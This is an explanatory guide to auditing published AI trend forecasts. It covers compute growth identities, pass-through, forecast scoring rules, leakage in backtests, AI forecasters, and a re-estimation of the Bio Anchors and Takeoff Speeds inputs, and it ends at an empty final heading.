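# How to audit published AI forecasts for omitted factors and uneven pass-through

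## What a trend forecast contains and what an audit looks for

A trend forecast is a prediction made by measuring how fast a quantity has grown and extending that rate into the future. Forecasters have done this for the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI) systems and for the systems' cost and capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, gives a typical example. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and if that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much as today.

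An auditor checks such a forecast after the fact by splitting the published number into its inputs, comparing each input with what happened, and looking for influences the forecaster left out. Some forecasts turn out too fast and others too slow, and the procedure is the same for both.

### Compute, capability and cost

A model acquires its abilities during training, when a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits a large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Running the finished model for users is called inference and requires additional compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost, because a developer can copy a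 trained model without retraining it, and inference as a cost that recurs with every use.

Engineers also learn to do more with the same number of operations. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives both this definition and a second, the rise in capability over time at a fixed amount of compute. An auditor has to know which one a forecaster used, because a fall in compute is a multiple (such as three times less), while a rise in capability is measured in points on a scale.

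Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A run of 10^26 operations, with algorithms three times as efficient as in the base year, counts as 3 × 10^26 effective operations. In *GATE*'s notation, a dollar of hardware gives H operations a year and each operation is worth S effective ones, so the price of one unit of effective compute is 1/(H × S). The measure is convenient but rather crude. *GATE* notes that the measure ignores the supply and quality of data and reduces every kind of algorithmic improvement to a single number.

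Capability has no natural unit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they stop at 100, so forecasters often prefer scales without a ceiling. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the rise in the best models' ECI scores at 14 points a year since the autumn of 2024.

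Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. For each model, it then fits a curve of success probability against human task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. It also doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

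Cost is the easiest of the three to observe. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, and usually quote a price per million tokens. Because newer models do more with each token, forecasters also track the price at fixed capability, which is the lowest price for a given benchmark score on a given date.

### The chain and the growth identity

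These quantities form a chain. Money buys chips, chips train a model, training produces capability, people use the capability, and that use has an economic result. *GATE* models the whole chain, including the return of part of the extra output to chips and research. Most published forecasts cover only part of the chain. A forecast that extrapolates chip sales and then predicts an effect on wages depends on every link in between, whether or not it mentions them.

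For the early links there is an exact piece of bookkeeping, the growth identity:

> yearly growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × growth in length of training run × algorithmic progress

Each term is a yearly multiple. Suppose that in one year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations per second, runs last 1.2 times as long, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 1.2 × 3, or about 10.

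The identity holds only if its terms do not overlap, and "spending" tends to overlap with run length. It has to mean money for the chips themselves. If it means the cost of a single training run, it already includes the run's length, since longer runs cost more. Epoch AI has training cost growing 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x. Together these give 5.2x, close to the 5x it measures for training compute, though the match is rough because the periods differ. Multiplying by a further 1.4x for longer runs gives 7.3x, which is too high because it counts run length twice.

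Growth in training compute can also be split into hardware speed, number of chips and training time. Epoch AI did this for the ten largest models at each date since 2018, and found that hardware speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x. Epoch compared the logarithms of these rates, which add up to the logarithm of the total, and attributed about 40% of the growth to more chips and about a third to longer training. It left out utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves, because the growth it found there was small, at about 1.1x a year, though it had data for only 22 models. A forecast should treat any omitted factor this way, by naming it and giving its likely size.

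A harder problem is that the terms may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some improvements pay off more at larger scale, so growth in compute may account for most of the measured algorithmic progress. If so, a slowdown in spending would slow algorithmic progress too, and a forecaster who lowers only the compute term will still overestimate the pace of progress.

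### What a missing factor does over several years

A driver is an input whose growth pushes the forecast quantity in the predicted direction. An offsetting factor cancels some or all of a driver's effect, and an amplifying factor adds to it. Either can look small in a single year. This table uses invented numbers for a forecast that includes drivers growing 3x a year but omits a factor of 0.7x or 1.3x.

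| Years from start | Drivers only (3x a year) | With an offsetting factor of 0.7x | With an amplifying factor of 1.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 | 15 |
| 3 | 27 | 9.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 81 | 19 | 231 |

After four years, the drag has cut an 81-fold rise to about 19-fold. The error looks smaller when measured in time, since the rise reaches 81-fold after 5.9 years with the drag and 3.2 years with the boost, instead of four. Anyone comparing two audits should check whether they measure the error in multiples or in years.

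A driver that runs out slows a trend just as a drag does. Growth in the length of training runs is one driver that may run out. Epoch AI estimates, from the five largest models at each date since 2020, that run length has grown about 1.4x a year, but that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient because better chips and algorithms arrive before they finish. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this driver, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year, and compute would grow 163-fold over four years instead of 625-fold. Developers could also respond by buying more chips, in which case total growth would barely change. An auditor who finds that one driver has stopped therefore also has to check how the others changed in response.

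### Pass-through

Further along the chain there is no identity, only a response of one quantity to another. Pass-through measures it:

> pass-through = change in log output ÷ change in log input

Suppose the rent for AI chips rises 50% and a company that rents them raises the price of its service by 10%. Pass-through is the logarithm of 1.10 (0.0953) divided by the logarithm of 1.50 (0.4055), which is 0.24, so a little under a quarter of the proportional change in rent reached the customer. Dividing 10% by 50% gives 0.20, but if both prices later return to their old levels, the same method gives 0.27. The logarithmic method gives 0.24 in both directions. It also lets us multiply pass-throughs across successive steps. If use of the service responds to its price with a pass-through of −0.5, then use responds to chip rent with a pass-through of 0.24 × −0.5, or −0.12.

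The ratio does not establish a cause. The service might have become more expensive because of wages, and part of the rent increase might reach customers only when they renew their contracts.

Some familiar results in AI are pass-throughs under another name. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calculates that, under one standard scaling law, halving the error rate on a benchmark takes about 90 times the compute. That is a pass-through of −0.15 from compute to error, negative because the error falls as compute rises. This also explains why benchmark scores are unreliable for trend lines. The same 90-fold increase in compute adds ten points to a score of 80% but only one point to a score of 98%, because it halves the error in both cases.

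Pass-through can exceed one when another factor amplifies growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) grew 4.6x in a year while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6x, a pass-through of 1.6. A forecast based only on the chips would have underestimated the growth in agent capacity.

A single average can hide different effects. If half the customers in the 10% price rise example have fixed contracts and pay nothing extra while the other half pay 21% more, the average pass-through is still 0.24, but it is zero for the first group and 0.47 for the second. This is uneven transmission, and it is common in real AI data. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measure,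 puts time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times below those for software. Adoption also varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that coding assistants spread among developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that already match human diagnosis often need three to five more years before hospitals use them widely.

### Four kinds of fault

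If a forecaster's starting value is wrong, every later value is wrong by the same multiple, so a forecast that starts a third too low stays a third too low every year. The start date matters as much as the starting value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the 3,000-fold figure for growth in training compute by 2030, and elsewhere gives a figure of 125-fold. At fivefold growth a year, 125-fold takes three years and 3,000-fold takes about five, so start dates two years apart would be enough to explain the difference.

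A wrong rate does more harm, because it compounds. In the 2020 Bio Anchors report, a forecast of when AI would match human abilities, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed algorithmic progress of roughly 30% a year where later data showed about 200%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Errors in the starting value and the growth rate often occur together. Epoch AI describes a survey whose median respondent expected three AI companies to reach $16 billion of annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given respondents a starting value of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date; the true value was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies 3.4x growth from the supplied value, while actual growth from the true value was 4.8x. The starting value was too low by a factor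 of 1.36 and the growth by a factor of about 1.4, so each accounts for roughly half of the miss. Epoch puts more weight on growth, because many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating 2x to 3x a year, and even 3x growth from the true value would have given only $19.2 billion.

An omitted factor is sometimes hard to distinguish from a wrong rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it considered this figure very uncertain, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. But Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex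 Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. On METR's account, older trend lines omitted an amplifying factor, the use of AI in research. If Imas and Garicano are right, much of the error was in the rate forecasters assumed for a driver they had already included. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

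The remaining fault is a wrong link between input and outcome. A forecast can have correct inputs and still fail if what it measures does not lead to the outcome the forecaster assumed. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the tasks in those records were about 9 minutes long at Google and, after Naam's adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times people who are new to the task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of at least three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work and whatever else the benchmark tasks lack.

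Faults can also cancel, which makes a forecast right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows 3x a year, but a forecaster starts it at 2 and has it grow 2.5x a year. The forecast is too high after one year (5 against a true value of 3), close after four (78 against 81), and less than half the true value after eight (about 3,050 against 6,561). Scoring the forecast only at year four would not reveal the error to come.

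## How forecast error is measured

An auditor scores a forecast by comparing it with the recorded outcome, called the resolution, using a rule that expresses the difference as a number. The right rule depends on whether the forecaster published a probability, a range or a single figure.

### Probabilities

The usual measure for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is zero at best and otherwise negative. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. AI solved one, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.95², or 0.90,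 and a log score of ln 0.05, or −3.0. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.98 and −4.6. The two Brier scores are close, but the log score penalizes near-certainty heavily when it is wrong, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

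> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. Accuracy, the share of events for which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is not proper, because 51% and 99% count the same.

The leftover term, q(1 − q), is a penalty that forecasters can't avoid unless they know more than the odds. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for a 5% event, so an average Brier score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the coin-toss questions averages 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin-toss questions looks better, with an average of about 0.10.

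Calibration is a separate measure of whether events happen as often as forecast. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose 100 cardinals are electing a pope from among themselves. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the 100 wins. A second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each, including the eventual winner, and everyone else 0.5%. The second forecaster is worse calibrated but more useful, and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

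### Ranges and quantities

Forecasters of compute or revenue often give a range, such as a 90% interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, and for 90% intervals it should be close to 90%. If only 14 of 20 outcomes fall inside, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because sound and independent intervals would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Forecasters can raise their coverage just by widening their ranges, since a range from zero to infinity contains every outcome. The interval score, where lower is better, discourages this by adding the width of a 90% range to 20 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it.

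When a forecast gives a single figure for a quantity that grows by multiples, the natural measure of its error is the log error, ln(actual ÷ forecast). If the actual value is 30, forecasts of 10 and 90 have log errors of 1.1 and −1.1, because each is wrong by a factor of three. As percentages of the actual value, the same errors are 67% and 200%, which makes the high forecast look much worse.

In the revenue survey described earlier, the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, which is a log error of 0.64, or a factor of 1.9. Dividing a log error by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor converts it into years. Revenue grew 4.8x that year, so the median forecast was 0.64 ÷ 1.57 = 0.41 years behind, or about five months.

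### Baselines and correlated questions

A forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with that of a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "the past trend continues" or "the market price is right". The forecaster has to beat the baseline to show any skill. A common measure of skill is calculated by dividing the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's and subtracting the result from one. It is positive only if the forecaster did better than the baseline.

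ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems and people on questions about future events, takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and shows entrants the market's recent price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market on these questions. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a system that submits the price it was shown. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.0830 on 57 resolved market questions, against 0.1003 for the market, which is a skill score of 0.17. That lead is statistically significant before the correction but not after it.

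Fifty-seven questions may also amount to far fewer independent tests. If every pair of errors among n questions has the correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

> n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ρ = 0.3, thirty questions are worth about three, and no number of questions is worth more than 3.3. Questions about AI tend to share causes, since one unexpectedly strong model can decide a dozen questions about benchmarks, revenue and chip sales. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts therefore count the underestimates of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 as one large correlated failure, while others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly for AI. A longer list of misses from the same years would not settle this.

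Correlation between questions also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and the economy in 2025, many of which depend on the coming presidential election. A forecaster who honestly averages over both possible winners gets a middling score. One who treats a single winner as certain gets an excellent score about half the time, so lucky gamblers will tend to top the leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters over several separate periods.

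### How far a trend forecast should miss

For a trend forecast, statistical theory gives the error to expect even if nothing about the trend changes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the log cost, then

> y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + shock

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and the shocks are independent with standard deviation σ. Each shock is permanent, so a bad year moves the whole later path. Fitting a straight line through the data assumes instead that the quantity returns to the line after every disturbance, which makes long-range forecasts look safer than they are.

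The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times that estimate. Its error has two parts:

> error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next τ shocks

An average of m independent changes has variance σ²/m, and multiplying by τ multiplies the variance by τ², so the first part contributes σ²τ²/m. The second part contributes σ²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

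> error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With σ = 0.3, five past changes and a horizon of three years, the variance is 0.09 × (3 + 9/5) = 0.432, and the standard deviation is 0.657. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 1.29 on the log scale, or a factor of e^1.29 = 3.6. The range therefore runs from the forecast divided by 3.6 to the forecast multiplied by 3.6, even if the trend never changes. This σ is realistic for computing, as Farmer and Lafond estimate 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips. The table gives the range for other horizons.

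| Years ahead | 95% range, 5 past changes | 95% range, 16 past changes | Share of variance from estimating the drift (5 changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9x either way | 1.8x | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6x | 3.0x | 38% |
| 5 | 6.4x | 4.5x | 50% |
| 10 | 25x | 10.7x | 67% |

A longer record does little to narrow the error range early in a forecast, because most of the error at that stage comes from shocks that have not happened yet. Ten years ahead, a longer record cuts the range by more than half.

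Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on real cost records. They began with 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For the remaining 53, they made forecasts from every possible past year, using only the previous five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to shocks not being independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They also found some evidence that progress was slower than the trend implied at horizons beyond 11 years.

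The 13 exclusions may make the method look more accurate than it is. They include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and a forecaster at the time could not have known to leave it out.

A forecaster with five data points has to estimate σ as well. This calls for a distribution with fatter tails (Student's t), which widens the example's three-year range from 3.6x to 6.2x. Doubling the variance to match the errors Farmer and Lafond observed then widens it to about 13x. A published AI forecast with a much narrower range needs a longer record or steadier data.

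AI data also violate the theory's assumptions, especially the assumption that drift is constant. If a quantity that has grown 3x a year starts growing twice as fast on a log scale, it grows 9x a year, and after three years the old trend is too low by a factor of 27. The formula does not account for such changes. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace would be one example.

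Short records are another difficulty, and more frequent data do not remove it. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so splitting a two-year record into 24 monthly changes instead of two yearly ones does not change the error of a three-year forecast. Monthly data improve only the estimate of σ.

Many AI series also track the best result so far, which can never fall, so the shocks are lopsided. Models appear at irregular intervals, and their scores contain measurement error. If one year's score is too high by chance, that year's change looks too large and the next one too small. Modeling the series as a random walk would count this temporary noise as two permanent shocks and make the long-range error look larger than it is.

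### Trend laws and expert judgement

Forecasters can extrapolate costs from production as well as from time. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law uses annual production instead, and the other three laws combine these or add a lag. Nagy and colleagues fitted each law to the data before a chosen date, forecast the later costs, and scored the forecasts by log error.

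Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. Nordhaus's law, which combines Wright's and Moore's, fitted the past well but then made large, erratic errors, so it was dropped from the comparison. The test favored Wright's law, which predicts cost at a given level of production, by supplying production figures that a real forecaster would also have to predict. Differences in forecast error between laws were about a tenth of those between technologies, so an auditor learns more from how erratically a technology's cost has changed than from which law the forecaster chose.

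The two laws perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−at) while cumulative production rises as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. AI spending, compute and elapsed time have also risen together, so a forecaster can fit any of them to past progress. The fits give different predictions only when one of the inputs changes pace.

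In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies with costs in 2019. They collected ranges that experts had given in earlier years and produced ranges for the same dates from versions of Wright's and Moore's laws. The models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, a research centre involved in the work. But six related technologies over at most ten years are a small sample, and the researchers do not conclude that models are better in general. Both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall in five of the six cases.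 Meng and colleagues attribute this to policy and market changes across the whole energy sector, which sped up cost declines for several technologies at once and which neither past prices nor expert opinion had captured.

Experts' ranges are often too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviews of past technology forecasts find outcomes outside the stated range too often. For AI, there was evidence of overconfidence before any outcomes were known. The researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of a personal website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of human entrants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) observes that the answers were so narrow and so scattered that at least half must be wrong whatever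 the outcome, even though respondents could have answered "0 to 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence throughout the survey, among people who expected rapid progress and people who expected very little.

### Backtesting and leakage

The tests of trend laws above are all backtests, in which someone runs a forecasting method on past data and compares its output with what followed. Backtesting saves years of waiting, but it works only if no later information leaks into the forecast.

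When a formula is backtested, later information usually leaks in through the data. Paleka and colleagues cite Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original figures, so a backtest "as of 2000" may use numbers that nobody had in 2000. Estimates of training compute pose the same problem for AI forecasts, so an auditor should use the version available on the forecast date.

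Language models are much harder to test this way, because their training text may describe the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this temporal knowledge leakage. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions and found that models given this instruction still did better than models that really lacked the knowledge.

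Paleka and colleagues describe less obvious leaks. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the question is part of a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been recorded before 2026. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. Search engines can also leak later information. When a search for "wuhan" is limited to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently feature the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

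Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on events after each model's cutoff, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still did better on the earlier events, the usual sign of leakage. The likely reason is recency, since a model's training data legitimately contain more information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish recency from leakage, however many questions are used.

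Even a small leak matters because the Brier score squares the forecast's error. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the true outcome, the error is multiplied by (1 − w) and the Brier score by (1 − w)². With w = 0.5, the Brier score falls to a quarter of its leak-free value, so the forecast gets 75% of the improvement that full memorisation would give.

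Zhang and Stadie propose checking backtests for leaked outcomes rather than abandoning them. One method is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the training cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised answers stop there. Another is to compare the model with one that has a similar recency pattern but cannot have seen the outcomes. When they planted known leaks in otherwise identical models, these methods detected the leaks.

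### AI forecasters

AI forecasters search for news and data and then estimate probabilities, usually with one or more language models. They are attractive for audits because they can repeat a forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes developers who give their systems snapshots of past data and test how different instructions or information would have changed a prediction. An auditor could run an old forecast the same way, with and without a suspected missing factor, provided the model has no information about the outcome.

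On ordinary short-range questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points on the institute's own benchmark, ForecastBench. Extending the trend, it predicted parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. This was four months earlier than the central forecast and within the interval, although a system becomes statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters before it fully matches them. For the best system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value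 of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024 in which people worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. It also suspects AI systems of copying market prices, since one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus notes that the superforecasters saw market prices too and referred to them in their reasoning, which somewhat weakens the second objection.

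Each season, the forecasting platform Metaculus has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions, so the AI systems aren't compared with old human scores. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both humans and AI systems, for the first time.

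Forecasts about AI policy and investment often depend on a condition, such as what will happen to prices if a government restricts chip exports. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Conditional questions are hard to score because the condition often never comes true. Even a correct answer may not show causation. For example, a party might be more likely to win an election during a recession, so its victory would predict a weak economy without causing one. To measure causal forecasts directly, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

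A 25-year forecast takes 25 years to test. Astral Codex Ten cites a single study of forecasts over that span, which covers only human forecasters.

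## Re-estimating each input: Bio Anchors and the Takeoff Speeds model

A score measures how far a forecast missed but does not identify the input that caused the miss. To find that input, an auditor replaces the assumptions with measured values and reruns the forecast. Several people have done this for Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, and for its successor, the Takeoff Speeds model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. They agree on which error was largest but not on how many years it shifted the forecasts.

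### How the two models produce a date

Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative, with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. The estimate depends on how much training compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, and how quickly AI development would reach that amount. Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so Cotra used guesses based on biological quantities, such as the computing power of a human brain, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, and the computation of all animals over evolution. Cotra combined these "anchors" into one weighted distribution spanning many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

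*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the three forecasts that determine how fast effective compute grows. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040, with an eventual ceiling at 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra also expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Multiplying the three together gives the effective compute a developer could afford in a given year. The share of the distribution of compute requirements below that amount is the probability that someone could train transformative AI by then. With Cotra's best guesses, that probability was 8% for 2030, 46% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as an overall median and moved it to 2040 in 2022. Other writers quote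 slightly different medians for the original report, such as 2052 in *Biological Anchors*, an early summary by Scott Alexander, and 2053 in Davidson's work.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) keeps Cotra's distribution for the training compute required but lets the rate of progress toward that requirement change over time. The requirement is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that could readily do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that using it would be profitable and that firms could adapt within a year. Davidson's median requirement is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

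Davidson also estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, but considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The evidence for these estimates is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap a factor of about 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggested a factor of about 100.

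If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, crossing a gap of four orders takes eight years. A fuller simulation of investment lengthened this to about 12 years, and adding the work AI would do in research and the economy cut it to about five. The simulation has a "wake-up" point, when AI can automate 6% of tasks and investors start spending much faster. Davidson ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. The median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors.

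### The inputs against the record

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed Bio Anchors and the Takeoff Speeds model on Astral Codex Ten, using input figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. That growth is the product of 3.6x from training compute, which matches the forecast total only by coincidence, and 3.0x from algorithms. The forecasts put algorithmic progress at about 1.3x, which implies about 2.8x for training compute. Taking logarithms of the forecast and observed growth rates then shows how much of the miss came from training compute and how much from algorithms.

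| Yearly growth in | Forecast | Observed | Share of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8x | 3.6x | 24% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x | 76% |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | 100% |

Alexander judges the forecasts of spending and of operations per dollar to have been close. For operations per dollar, the growth rate was close but the starting value was much further off. A price that halves every 2.5 years means operations per dollar grow 1.32x a year, and Epoch AI measured 1.49x. In 2022 Cotra listed three corrections to the starting value, which Hadshar quotes: a newer chip was two to three times better per dollar than the reference chip, large companies paid two to three times less than the assumed price, and training runs used about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections imply that the starting value was too low by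 a factor of 6 to 13. At the forecast growth rate of 3.6x a year, that error alone delays the forecast date by 1.4 to 2 years.

The spending forecast had the opposite fault. Cotra thought a training run costing at least $20 million was likely by the end of 2020, so reaching her forecast of $1 billion in 2025 required growth of about 2.2x a year. Actual spending grew at least that fast, but the forecast spending level was too high for a while. In 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date was still less than a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2025.

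Forecasters with more recent information did worse on both inputs. At the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted some of the same quantities. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, which developers had already exceeded by 2023. Some of their forecasts for 2024 chip prices were higher than prices already available, because forecasters had started from an outdated Wikipedia article. On one team, five of the eight forecasters had used faulty data.

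Cotra and Davidson forecast the cost of the compute in a single training run, which already includes the run's length. Alexander also says that both forecasts ignored the growing length of runs, but his table lists length separately because its spending term covers chips and data centers. Neither forecast showed how much of the growth in spending came from longer runs, which can't lengthen forever.

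### Where the 30% came from

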